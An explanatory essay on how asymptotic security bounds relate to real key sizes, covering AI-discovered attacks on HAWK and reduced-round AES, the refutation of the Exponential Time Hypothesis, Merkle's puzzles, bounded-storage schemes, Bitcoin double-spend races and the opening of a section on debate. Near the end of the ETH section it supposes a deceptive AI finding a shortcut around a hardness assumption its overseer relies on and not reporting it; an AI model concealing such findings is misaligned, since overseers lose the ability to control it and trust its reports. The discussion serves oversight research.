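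The blog post also describes the attack as halving HAWK's key strength, which fits the heuristic column better than the proved one. For HAWK-512, the heuristic figure of 81 is a little over half of 150, while the proved figure of 108 is almost three quarters. The proof allows for about 2^22 solutions of the shortest vector problem, while the designers' original estimate included only 512. The heuristic estimate also assumes, as is common in the field, that the attack will succeed in fewer dimensions than the proof requires.

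Straznickas and Weis ran an attack on HAWK-256, a small version that the designers published as a challenge. They recovered working keys for two public keys, in a few hours each, on one 96-core server. They did not try HAWK-512.

The attack still takes exponential time, so doubling the key size restores the security margin. On the heuristic estimate, HAWK-1024 now takes about as much work to break as HAWK-512 was supposed to. But HAWK's appeal was its efficiency, and doubling the keys would give up much of that advantage over rival schemes. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) lists fast signing and checking and signatures of only 555 bytes. The designers could also have moved HAWK to a number system without the symmetry, though a weaker attack would still have applied there. They withdrew it on 29 July 2026, the day after Anthropic published the attack.

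### When a longer key doesn't help

SIKE, another post-quantum candidate, was a method for two parties to agree on a secret key. It reached the fourth round of NIST's selection process before the cryptographers Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in 2022. According to Anthropic, the attack took an hour on a laptop.

SIKE relied on the difficulty of finding a path between two elliptic curves. Its users also had to publish where their secret path sent certain points, and Castryck and Decru used those points to reconstruct the path, without showing that the path-finding problem is easy in general. Their attack runs in polynomial time. Lengthening the key would have slowed it only modestly while also slowing honest users, so no practical key size could have made SIKE secure.

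AI models have found severe breaks too. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* reports that two Claude models independently found a way to recover the full 128-bit key of an encryption scheme called SpoC with two queries to a system using it. SpoC never became a standard.

The difference between HAWK and SIKE is how fast the attack's running time grows with the size of the key. Here is what doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 does against four attacks. The second is the number field sieve and the others are made up for comparison:

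| Running time of the attack | Steps at n = 1,024 | Steps at n = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(n/10), exponential | 2^102 | 2^205 |
| Number field sieve | 2^87 | 2^117 |
| n^(log₂ n), quasi-polynomial | 2^100 | 2^121 |
| n^3, polynomial | 2^30 | 2^33 |

A constant-factor speedup, such as the one from moving to GPUs, lowers both numbers in a table row by the same number of bits, and a somewhat longer key makes up for it. The HAWK attack roughly halved the exponent but left it growing in proportion to n, so the designers could recover the lost security by doubling n. After an attack that moves a scheme to a lower row, every later increase in key length adds less security.

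An attack can weaken how a scheme's security grows with key size without threatening any key in use. In November 2026 Anthropic shared a quasi-polynomial-time quantum attack on structured lattices, the kind used in two of NIST's post-quantum standards. CIRG, a panel of cryptographers that reviews reported breaks, judges in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that at the standards' actual sizes the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far out of reach. But if NIST scaled the standards up in a certain way, their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon, and considers it an open question whether the improvements will reach practical sizes.

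### An attack that took longer to check than to find

Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES. With a 128-bit key, AES scrambles its input in ten rounds. Cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to learn how much security margin the full cipher has. The best attack of its type on seven rounds dated from 2013.

That attack precomputes a large table, then guesses parts of the key and checks each guess for a match in the table. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint that does not depend on one of the nine key bytes the attacker has to guess. Skipping that byte cuts the number of guesses by a factor of 256, but each fingerprint takes longer to compute, and the model needed further shortcuts to keep most of the saving. The estimated time fell from 2^99 steps to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4.

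Anthropic describes this as a 200- to 800-fold speedup. But the attacker must still get the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages, which is impossible in practice and is now a larger obstacle than the computation. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* therefore favors the paper's second version, which balances data and computation at about 2^96.3, only a 6.5-fold improvement. Neither version works against all ten rounds. Extra rounds protect a cipher much as extra key bits do, and AES with a 256-bit key uses 14.

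The model took about a week to develop this attack, while two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Nobody can run an attack that takes 2^89 steps, so they had to check the argument itself. For HAWK, they could run the program and see whether the recovered key produced valid signatures. Anthropic points out that its researchers were not experts in cryptography, so specialists might have needed less time. But it expects checking to become a bottleneck as models produce more results.

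An overseer judging an AI system's work faces the same problem whenever the answer can't be checked quickly. On NIST's mailing list, the cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen proposed that AI-assisted attacks always come with a proof that a computer can check or a working demonstration on a smaller version of the scheme.

### Does AI review help the defenders more?

Better attacks also help the people who design and choose cryptographic schemes. Saarinen argues that security improves because AI can't find bugs that aren't there. HAWK supports this argument, since it was attacked before anyone had deployed it. The models can also expose false alarms. In June 2026 four cryptographers proposed a polynomial-time attack on HAWK that depended on four unproved assumptions. If it had worked, it would have been much worse than the attack Anthropic published a month later.

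Saarinen spent about two days using AI models to implement the attack. When he doubled n from 8 to 16, a quantity that affects how often the attack must repeat rose from 242 to about 87,000. He traced the problem to one of the four assumptions and concluded that the attack does not run in polynomial time.

The argument works best for schemes that are still under review. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* describes a greater concern about the proprietary and specialised ciphers in industrial equipment and small devices, which have had little outside review and may be impossible for their owners to replace. Secrets that have already crossed the internet are also exposed. In an advisory quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), the NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt it later. Replacing the scheme does not protect data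 they already have.

The NSA issued that advisory on 2 December 2026 because of new discoveries by AI companies. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the schemes or describe the methods. After receiving a briefing, Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, told people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. British officials said there was no immediate threat.

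If Prince is right about RSA, a few people already know a better attack than the best published one, which would take 10^12 GPU-years to break a 2,048-bit key. Without details of the better attack, other users can't calculate how much longer their keys would have to be, or whether any length would be enough. The official advice is to change schemes. NIST (2026) says it remains confident in its post-quantum standards and urges organisations to adopt them faster. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

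The new schemes could have undiscovered weaknesses, so CIRG encourages users to combine two schemes that rest on different mathematics. An attacker then has to break both. This is like choosing reviewers with different blind spots, except that cryptographers can say exactly which mathematical problems each scheme relies on.

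## The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis: what asymptotic bounds say about real sizes

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that supported a large body of theory in computer science. The result is even further from practical use than the quantum attack on structured lattices. On any input that fits in a computer's memory, OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility.

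### 3-SAT and the two hypotheses

A 3-SAT problem has n variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses. Each clause mentions at most three variables, for example "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether some setting of the variables makes every clause true. Checking one setting is easy, but there are 2^n of them, or about 10^30 for 100 variables.

3-SAT is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and every problem in NP can be translated into 3-SAT in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore prove that P = NP. If P ≠ NP, no such algorithm exists, but solving 3-SAT might still take only slightly more than polynomial time.

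In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a much stronger claim, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under this hypothesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. If c were 0.1, this minimum would double with every ten extra variables. As *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) explains, c has to be the same for all algorithms. A series of algorithms whose constants shrink toward zero would therefore refute the hypothesis, even if none of them was the fastest.

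The strong version, SETH, concerns k-SAT, in which clauses can mention up to k variables. Under SETH, trying every setting becomes essentially optimal as k grows. More exactly, for every ε > 0 there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. SETH implies ETH, so a refutation of ETH also refutes SETH.

Researchers proved by reduction that other problems are hard if ETH or SETH is true. One such problem is to find k people in a group of n who all know each other. Checking every set of k people takes about n^k steps, and ETH implied that no algorithm could do much better. According to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), hundreds, if not thousands, of results depended on ETH. Some cryptographic theory depended on it too. *Cryptography from Lossy Reductions* gives conditions under which ETH would imply that one-way functions exist, which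 are easy to compute but hard to invert.

### Two refutations

According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's algorithm on 16 October, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. An internal OpenAI model independently found a similar result. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which also describes how the company asked outside experts to organise the study of its new findings. The experts for ETH included Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis.

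Both companies published proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean can't check whether the theorem is the intended one, so a person still has to read the statement. Szeider did this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that OpenAI's Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted shorter, simpler proofs within days. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page proof a month later. They say the main ideas are their own, but they used ChatGPT extensively to explore and formalise them.

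For every fixed k, OpenAI's algorithm solves k-SAT in at most

2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

steps, apart from a polynomial factor. The O hides a constant C, so the exponent is n multiplied by C log log n / √(log n). The square root of log n grows faster than log log n, so this multiplier shrinks towards zero as n grows. Whatever c someone proposes, the exponent eventually falls below cn, which is what ETH said could not happen. Computer scientists call such a running time subexponential.

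But the multiplier shrinks very slowly. With natural logarithms and C = 1, it is about 0.71 for a million variables, 0.38 for 10^80 variables (roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe), and 0.16 for 10^1000 variables.

### How to count solutions without trying every setting

OpenAI's algorithm counts the variable settings that satisfy a formula, which also shows whether any exist. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version using a formula with three variables and two clauses, "A or B" and "B or C". Five of the eight settings satisfy both clauses. Because the clauses share B, one can't count the solutions to each separately and multiply, as one could if they had no variable in common.

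The algorithm changes the formula gradually until it does split:

1. Write true as 1 and false as 0, and replace "P or Q" with 1 − (1 − P)(1 − Q), which is 1 if the clause is satisfied and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the values of the two clauses and adding up the results for all eight settings gives 5.
2. In the second clause only, replace B with (1 − T) × B + T × C, where T is an adjustable number. The sum over all settings is now 5 − 2T.
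3. At T = 1 the second clause has become "C or C" and no longer mentions B. The formula splits into "A or B", which has three solutions, and "C", which has one, so the sum is 3 × 1 = 3.
4. The sum changes along a straight line with slope −2. Going back from T = 1 to T = 0 therefore adds 2, giving the correct count of 5.

A large formula usually doesn't split this cleanly. The algorithm divides the variables into groups and lets clauses in one group depend on a few summaries of another, such as how many of its variables are true. It must then try every combination of summary values. The straight line also becomes a more complicated curve, so the algorithm needs the curve's value and rates of change at several points. OpenAI's proof shows how to keep all this work below 2^(cn) for any c once n is large enough. The slightly better bound given above comes from another method, which combines small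 tables of numbers along a network.

### When the new bound is better than trying everything

OpenAI's paper doesn't give the constant C, so Dias and Lima tried various values and calculated how many variables a formula would need for the bound to fall below 2^n. They did the same for a better bound, 2^(Cn/√(ln n)), which applies when the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of the number of variables (bounded density).

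| Hidden constant C | Variables needed, general bound | Variables needed, bounded density |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 10^32 | about 55 |
| 3 | about 10^126 | about 8,100 |
| 5 | about 10^556 | about 7 × 10^10 |
| 10 | about 10^3517 | about 3 × 10^43 |

The last column would be encouraging if C were 2 or 3. Dias and Lima traced the constants through OpenAI's proof and found that C is about 600,000 for random 3-SAT formulas with 4.26 clauses per variable, close to the point where such formulas stop having solutions. With that value of C, the proof guarantees an improvement on 2^n only if the number of variables has more than 500 billion binary digits.

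For bounded-density formulas in general, the total number of variables and clauses must have more than a billion binary digits. A computer could store that number in about 130 megabytes. But the number of atoms in the observable universe has only about 266 binary digits, so no computer could store the formula itself.

Szeider asked instead at what input size the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. The version with the best bound does so only at 2^131071 variables and clauses. Between this threshold and the one Dias and Lima found, the algorithm uses a cleverer method, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it saves any time.

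Both calculations concern OpenAI's proof, and a later proof could have much smaller constants. But an algorithm that takes fewer than 2^n steps could still be slower than older 3-SAT algorithms, which already need far fewer. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new algorithm will beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind practical 3-SAT programs.

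### A consequence for one-way functions

One might require a very strong one-way function to take at least 2^(cn) steps to invert on n-bit inputs, for some constant c > 0. The new algorithm rules this out for every function that a linear-size circuit can compute, meaning one with at most a × n logic gates for some constant a. One example is a function whose n output bits each depend on only five input bits.

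Suppose an attacker has an output of such a function and wants an input that produces it:

1. The attacker introduces one variable for each input bit and one for the output of each gate, at most (a + 1) × n in total.
2. A few clauses describe each gate. Brunner and colleagues give the clauses for an OR gate with inputs x and y and output z: "not x, or z", "not y, or z", and "x, or y, or not z". They force z to be true exactly when x or y is.
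3. More clauses fix the circuit's output bits to the values the attacker has. The solutions of the whole formula now correspond exactly to the inputs that produce this output.
4. The attacker asks the 3-SAT algorithm whether there is a solution in which the first input bit is 0. If there is, the attacker fixes that bit at 0, and otherwise at 1. Repeating this for every bit gives a complete input after n runs.

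The formula has bounded density, so the whole attack takes 2^O(n/√(log n)) steps. For any constant c > 0, this is less than 2^(cn) when n is large enough.

The argument fails if the circuit is even slightly larger. With n log n gates, the formula has about n log n variables, and the exponent in the bound becomes roughly n × √(log n). That is more than n, so trying every input would be faster.

Cryptographers also usually ask for less than 2^(cn). *Unconditional Quantum PAC Learning Advantage in the Large Error Regime* (2026) uses a weaker standard, subexponential security, which requires only that, for some ε > 0, any attacker running for at most 2^(n^ε) steps has a negligible chance of success. If ε is 1/2, the limit is 2^(√n) steps. The bound on the new attack is far higher than this for large n, so it doesn't show that any function fails the standard. The usual definition, which covers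 only polynomial-time attackers, is weaker still.

No deployed key is weaker because of the result. A function with 256 input bits and ten gates per bit gives a formula with 2,816 variables. Even if C were 1, the bound would allow about 2^1000 steps, compared with 2^256 for trying every input. The extra variables for the gates add far more steps to the bound than the algorithm saves. With C = 1 and ten gates per bit, the bound falls below 2^n only when the input length n exceeds about 10^51 bits.

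### What remains hard

The result doesn't provide faster algorithms for all of NP, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through n cities, still take about 2^n steps. One can translate the problem into 3-SAT, but the translation needs too many variables. A natural translation has one for each combination of a city and a position in the tour, or n² in total. Even a subexponential algorithm would then take far more than 2^n steps. To get subexponential algorithms for all of NP this way, one would have to solve 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, where the power of n shrinks towards zero, and OpenAI's algorithm is far slower than that.

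*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists vertex cover among the problems that do benefit. Vertex cover is the problem of finding a small set of points that touches every link in a network. If the chosen points must also be connected to each other, the natural translation needs about n log n variables and the advantage disappears.

P versus NP remains open. Fortnow believes settling it will require new techniques that AI won't find on its own, although he admits he hadn't expected AI to be finding proofs so soon. A proof either way wouldn't establish whether real keys are safe. If P = NP, the algorithm that proves it might be too slow to use at any real key size. If P ≠ NP, some problems in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm, but a particular cipher could still be easy to break.

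### Replacing the lost assumption

The failure of ETH doesn't make the results that depended on it false, but they need new support. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt published in 1990. Brunner and colleagues prove that this hypothesis is equivalent to a weaker form of ETH, in which no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any ε > 0, which rules out 2^(n^0.99), for example. The new algorithm doesn't contradict the weaker form, because its exponent, n log log n / √(log n), eventually exceeds n^0.99.

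Many old results still hold with slightly smaller exponents. Suppose a translation turns every 3-SAT formula of size s into a problem of size about s². Under ETH, an algorithm for problems of size L would have needed at least 2^(c√L) steps for some c > 0. Under the older hypothesis, Brunner and colleagues can still rule out 2^(L^0.49). But they can no longer distinguish running times whose exponents differ only by a logarithmic factor.

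More precise replacements are riskier. Brunner and colleagues describe a family of hypotheses, one for each c, that rule out running times of 2^(L/(log L)^c). The new algorithms have already refuted every one with c below 1/2. According to *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026), theorists disagree about whether the weaker form of ETH is reasonable. Brunner and colleagues discuss what to assume if their own proposal fails.

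Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, responds to the refutations by proving lower bounds that don't depend on any hypothesis. The paper shows that circuits with a fixed number of layers can't do much better than exhaustive search on certain problems. A new algorithm can't overturn such a proof, but the proof doesn't cover ordinary programs, which can do much more than these circuits.

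### Asymptotic results and fixed systems

HAWK's designers withdrew it even though breaking it still takes exponential time. The refutation of ETH removed an exponential lower bound, but nobody had to change a key. Asymptotic bounds therefore don't determine whether a system of fixed size is secure.

The same applies to theorems about overseeing AI. A proof that an overseer can check a model's work in polynomial time doesn't help if the check is still too slow to run. A proof that every overseer of some kind must eventually fail might describe only models far larger than anyone will build. In both cases the developer needs numbers for the specific model being overseen.

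The quantum attack on structured lattices shows that an asymptotic break can still be a useful warning. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) recalls asking in 2022 why NIST didn't accept longer keys in exchange for a less structured problem, which seemed less likely to have a clever solution. Users have time to make that change while the attack remains impractical.

The refutation of ETH also weakens a common reason for trusting hardness assumptions, which is that many capable people have tried and failed to break them. ETH had stood since 1999, and then two companies' models refuted it within days of each other. Human researchers' 27 years of failure turned out to be a poor guide to what AI could find. An overseer who relies on a hardness assumption to restrain an AI also faces the problem that the AI may be the system best able to find a shortcut and, if it is deceptive, would have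 a reason not to report it.

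## Merkle's puzzles and Bitcoin: security relative to honest parties

Cryptography also has relative bounds, which compare the attacker's resources with those of the honest parties. In 1974 Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, devised a way for two people to agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper hears everything they send. The two people's advantage over the eavesdropper grows with the work they do.

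### Merkle's puzzles

Cryptographers call the two people Alice and Bob and the eavesdropper Eve. In the version that Merkle (1978) published as *Secure Communications Over Insecure Channels*, the method has three steps:

1. Alice makes N puzzles. Each is a short message encrypted with a deliberately weak key, so that anyone can solve it in about N attempts. If N is a million, a 20-bit key is about right. The message contains an identification number, a full-length secret key and a fixed marker that tells the solver the decryption worked.
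2. Alice sends all the puzzles to Bob. He picks one at random, solves it and sends back its identification number in the open.
3. Alice looks up the secret key that belongs to that number, and she and Bob now share it.

Eve has seen the puzzles and the number, but she can only find out which puzzle contains the number by solving them, and on average she must solve half. Alice and Bob each do about N steps of work, while Eve does on the order of N².

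Suppose N is a million and everyone's computer makes a million attempts a second. Bob solves his puzzle in at most one second. Eve may need 10^12 attempts, which would take about 12 days. If her computer is a million times faster than Bob's, she also finishes in a second, and the scheme no longer protects anything.

If Eve becomes a thousand times faster, Alice and Bob need about 32 times as many puzzles to stay equally secure, because her work grows with the square of the number of puzzles. Their own work also becomes about 32 times as large, whereas a cipher's user would need only ten more bits of key.

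Alice and Bob still benefit when everyone's computers speed up equally. Barak and Mahmoody (2008) credit this argument to Merkle in *Merkle's Key Agreement Protocol is Optimal*. If all computers become a thousand times faster, Alice and Bob can use a billion puzzles and still finish in a second. Eve then needs up to 10^18 attempts, which take 32 years at a billion per second. In general, if the honest computers become h times as fast and Eve's become a times as fast, the time she needs changes by a factor of h²/a, so the scheme gets stronger as long as a is less than h².

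Eve might also be lucky and find Bob's puzzle early. If she has time to solve 1% of the puzzles, her chance is 1%. *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels (1974)* (Merkle, 2002) reprints a 1975 draft in which Merkle suggests that Bob solve several puzzles, so that Eve has to find them all. With three puzzles, her chance falls to about one in a million, while Bob's work only triples. But this doesn't help against an Eve who has time to solve every puzzle.

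Merkle admitted that realistic security would require a large N and a lot of resources. For Eve to face 2^128 attempts, Alice would have to make 2^64 puzzles. At 32 bytes each, they would total about 590 billion gigabytes. *On the Communication Complexity of Key-Agreement Protocols* (2021) also describes the scheme as probably impractical, because the amount of data Alice and Bob must send grows along with their work.

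### Why the gap is only quadratic

Merkle conjectured that some other method would give an exponential gap. By the time his paper appeared, other cryptographers had proposed RSA and the Diffie-Hellman key exchange, and nobody knew a polynomial-time attack on either. Both rely on algebraic problems whose structure an attacker may be able to exploit, as Mythos Preview did with HAWK's hidden symmetry. Merkle's puzzles need only a good scrambling function with no special structure.

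Cryptographers study such schemes in the random-oracle model, in which everyone can learn about the same perfectly random function only by looking up its values. They count each party's lookups and ignore all other computation. Barak and Mahmoody proved that in this model no scheme can improve on Merkle's by more than a constant factor. If Alice and Bob each make n lookups, Eve can find their key with high probability using on the order of n² lookups.

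The best earlier attack, from 1989, needed about n^6 lookups, so it was still possible that a practical scheme existed in which Alice and Bob make a billion lookups and Eve needs 10^54. Under the new bound, she needs only about 10^18, ignoring the constant factor.

Both attacks work because Alice and Bob can get a secret advantage only from values they have both looked up. In the 1989 attack, Eve simulates many runs of their programs that fit the messages she has seen, and looks up whatever those runs look up, which eventually covers the values Alice and Bob have in common. Barak and Mahmoody use more information about how Alice's and Bob's lookups are related, so Eve makes fewer unnecessary lookups in their attack.

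Even the quadratic gap disappears if Eve has a quantum computer and Alice and Bob use Merkle's original scheme. Grover's algorithm lets her search n² possibilities with about n lookups, roughly as many as the honest parties make. Barak and Mahmoody mention a later scheme that raises her work to almost n^1.5. All these results assume a perfectly random function, but a real hash function might have a shortcut.

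### Limiting the attacker's memory

In 1990 Ueli Maurer proposed the bounded-storage model, which limits Eve's memory but not her computing power. For example, a satellite broadcasts a random string too long for her to store in full. Alice and Bob already share a short key that specifies which bits of the string to read, and they turn those bits into a long one-time pad.

Suppose Eve stores half of the broadcast. If each pad bit were a single broadcast bit, she would know half of the pad. Alice and Bob therefore make each pad bit by adding m bits from independently chosen positions, again with 1 + 1 = 0. If Eve lacks even one of the m bits, the sum is equally likely to be 0 or 1 to her. She has all of them with probability 1/2^m, or about one in a million for m = 20. The number m is a security parameter, since each extra position halves Eve's chance and requires Alice and Bob each to read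 only one more bit.

Eve could also store combinations of bits, such as sums of many bits, rather than individual bits. Dziembowski and Maurer (2004), in *Optimal Randomizer Efficiency in the Bounded-Storage Model*, proved that the scheme is secure whatever she computes from the broadcast, as long as she stores less than a certain fraction of the broadcast's length. In theory that fraction can be arbitrarily close to 1, but for practical sizes they prove security only for a fraction of about 10%.

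In their example, Eve can store 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes. A source broadcasts 100 gigabits a second for about a day and a half, producing 12.5 times as much data as she can store. Alice and Bob start with a 6,000-bit key and need to read only one in 10,000 of the broadcast bits to obtain a 10-gigabit pad.

Buying more memory after the broadcast doesn't help Eve, because the bits she failed to store are gone. Even learning the shared key later only tells her which bits she should have kept. Harnik and Naor's *On Everlasting Security in the Hybrid Bounded Storage Model* calls this property everlasting security. Users of the bounded-storage model need to know how much Eve can store during the broadcast, but unlike users of RSA, they don't have to forecast decades of progress.

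Alice and Bob can also do without a shared key if they have more memory. Each stores bits from randomly chosen positions in the broadcast, and afterward they compare positions in public. If the broadcast has 10^12 bits and each keeps ten million, they will have about 100 positions in common. If Eve stored half of the broadcast, 50,000 times as much as either of them, the probability that she has all 100 of those bits is 1/2^100.

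*On Bounded Storage Key Agreement and One-Way Functions* (Brzuska, Couteau and colleagues, 2024) groups this kind of scheme with Merkle's puzzles as "birthday bound" protocols. The name comes from the high chance that two people in a small group share a birthday. The honest parties need memory of at least about the square root of the broadcast's length. The scheme is therefore secure only if Eve's memory is at most about the square of theirs, which is the same gap as in Merkle's scheme.

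That limit assumes a single long broadcast. *Speak Much, Remember Little*, by Dodis, Quach and Wichs, shows that many long broadcasts can keep Alice and Bob secure even when Eve's memory is exponentially larger than theirs. This requires much more communication. If Alice and Bob can store n bits and Eve can store M, the number of broadcasts grows roughly in proportion to M/n², and each must be longer than Eve's memory.

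The parties could instead agree on the short key with an ordinary method such as Diffie-Hellman, but this can be insecure even if Eve can't break the method until the broadcast is over. Harnik and Naor describe a counterexample, built on a contrived key-agreement method, in which Eve can eventually decrypt the whole message. They also show that the usual kind of reduction can't prove such combinations of key agreement and broadcast secure.

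### Bitcoin's race between honest miners and an attacker

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bank, and its security depends on the honest participants' share of the computing power. Nakamoto's *Bitcoin* describes how users record payments in a chain of blocks. To add a block, a computer called a miner keeps changing a number in it until the block's hash falls below a set threshold. Each attempt has the same independent chance of success, so a miner with 10% of the computing power finds about 10% of the blocks. If two versions of the chain conflict, users accept the longer one.

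An attacker can pay a merchant, wait for the goods, and then publish a longer chain in which the payment never happened. Let p be the honest miners' share of the computing power and q = 1 − p the attacker's. Write c for the attacker's chance of ever making up a deficit of one block. With probability q the attacker finds the next block and catches up. With probability p the honest miners find it, and the attacker must now make up one block twice, which happens with probability c². Therefore

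c = q + p × c².

The two solutions are 1 and q/p. If q is smaller than p, the attacker falls further behind on average and the correct solution is q/p. Otherwise it is 1, and the attacker is certain to catch up eventually. An attacker who is z blocks behind has to make up one block z times. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2017) point out in *Double spend races* that what happened earlier in the race doesn't affect the next step, so the probabilities multiply. The chance of catching up is therefore (q/p)^z when q is smaller than p.

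The table compares this with the attacker's chance of success when a merchant waits for six blocks before handing over the goods, calculated with Grunspan and Pérez-Marco's exact formula.

| Attacker's share q | Chance of catching up from six blocks behind | Chance if the merchant waits for six blocks | Blocks to wait for a risk below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 0.000002 | about 0.0006 | 6 |
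| 0.3 | about 0.006 | about 0.16 | 32 |
| 0.45 | about 0.30 | about 0.73 | 539 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | no number is enough |

The merchant's risk is higher because the attacker starts mining in secret as soon as the payment is sent, and so is usually fewer than six blocks behind when the merchant has seen six. Nakamoto's full calculation allows for this and gives 0.00024 for q = 0.1, over a hundred times the simple figure. But it assumes the honest miners take exactly the average time to find their blocks. They are sometimes slower, which gives the attacker more time, and the exact figure is 0.00059.

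Many merchants wait for six blocks before accepting a payment. Rosenfeld (2012), in *Analysis of hashrate-based double-spending*, calls this number arbitrary because it is based on assuming that an attacker has at most 10% of the computing power and that a 0.1% risk is acceptable. Against an attacker with 45%, the merchant would have to wait for 539 blocks, or almost a week, to keep the same risk.

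The formula contains only q/p, the ratio of the attacker's computing power to the honest miners'. If everyone's machines become a thousand times faster, the Bitcoin software makes blocks harder to find, and q/p stays the same. But if an attacker with 10% of the computing power becomes nine times as fast while the honest miners' speed stays the same, the shares become equal and waiting no longer helps.

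An attacker could gain a larger share of the mining power by buying machines or by finding a secret shortcut for computing the hash function. If the other miners learned the shortcut, the shares would return to what they were before the attacker found it.

In practice, the attacker needs slightly less than half of the computing power. A new block takes time to travel across the network, and until it arrives, other honest miners waste work extending an older one. Blake, Feng and colleagues (2026) proved that the chain keeps gaining honest blocks as long as the honest miners' mining rate, reduced to allow for these delays, exceeds the attacker's. If delays wasted 10% of the honest work, the attacker would need about 47% of the computing power.

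The honest majority also has to last, because an attacker who gains a majority later can replace old blocks. Eve, by contrast, can't recover an old broadcast by gaining memory later. Replacing old blocks would still be slow. An attacker with 60% of the computing power gains one block on the honest miners for every five that the two sides find in total, so replacing a year's worth would take about five years if blocks stayed equally hard to find.

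### When repetition makes a relative bound strong

Waiting for more blocks and adding more broadcast bits both work by repetition. If an attacker succeeds in each trial with probability r and the trials are independent, the chance of succeeding in all k trials is r^k. Getting this below 2^-100 takes 101 trials if r is 0.5, 658 if r is 0.9 and 6,897 if r is 0.99, and no number of trials is enough if r is 1.

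A relative bound therefore supports a security parameter of this kind only while the attacker's relative resources stay below a threshold. In Bitcoin, the attacker must have less computing power than the honest miners. In the bounded-storage model, Eve must have too little memory to store the whole broadcast.

Merkle's puzzles offer no comparable gain, because Eve always succeeds if she has enough time to solve all the puzzles. If Alice and Bob run the scheme k times and combine the keys, they multiply both Eve's work and their own by k.

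Repetition also fails if the trials aren't independent. Suppose Alice and Bob made each pad bit from 20 neighbouring broadcast bits instead of 20 scattered ones. If Eve stored the first half of the broadcast, she would have all 20 bits about half the time. Using 200 neighbouring bits would hardly reduce her chance.

Independent trials are not always enough when security rests on a hard computational problem, because an attacker who sees all the trials at once may be able to work on them together. *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN* (2026) calls the direct product, which asks for the answers to k independent copies of a problem, a powerful tool for making problems harder. *Average-Case Complexity* presents a related result for yes-or-no problems, Yao's XOR lemma. Suppose every circuit up to some size gets at least a fraction δ of random cases wrong. The lemma shows that if an attacker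 must instead say whether the number of "yes" answers among k independent cases is odd, the attacker's advantage over guessing shrinks to roughly (1 − δ)^k. With δ = 0.1 and k = 100, that is about 0.00003.

The lemma guarantees this only against circuits smaller than the original ones, and they must be smaller still as the target advantage shrinks. To make an attacker's advantage tiny this way, a designer has to start with a problem that is hard even for attackers far larger than those the scheme is meant to stop.

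## Debate: a limited judge and two stronger AIs

Merkle's puzzles, the bounded-storage model and Bitcoin all limit the attacker's resources relative to the honest parties'. Another approach limits only the checker and allows the party making a claim unlimited computing power. AI safety via debate takes this approach by having two AIs argue against each other before a weaker judge, who should reach the right answer however capable the AIs are.

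### Checking a claim from an all-powerful prover

An interactive proof is a conversation between a prover, who makes a claim, and a verifier, who has limited time and can flip coins. Suppose a colour-blind judge holds two cards that look alike, and a prover claims that one is red and the other green. Out of the prover's sight, the judge flips a coin to decide whether to swap the cards, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. The prover always knows if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

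More intelligence doesn't improve those odds, because two identical cards carry no information about the coin. The number of rounds is therefore a true security parameter. Each round takes the judge a few seconds and halves a cheater's chance of success, because the fresh coin flips make the rounds independent.

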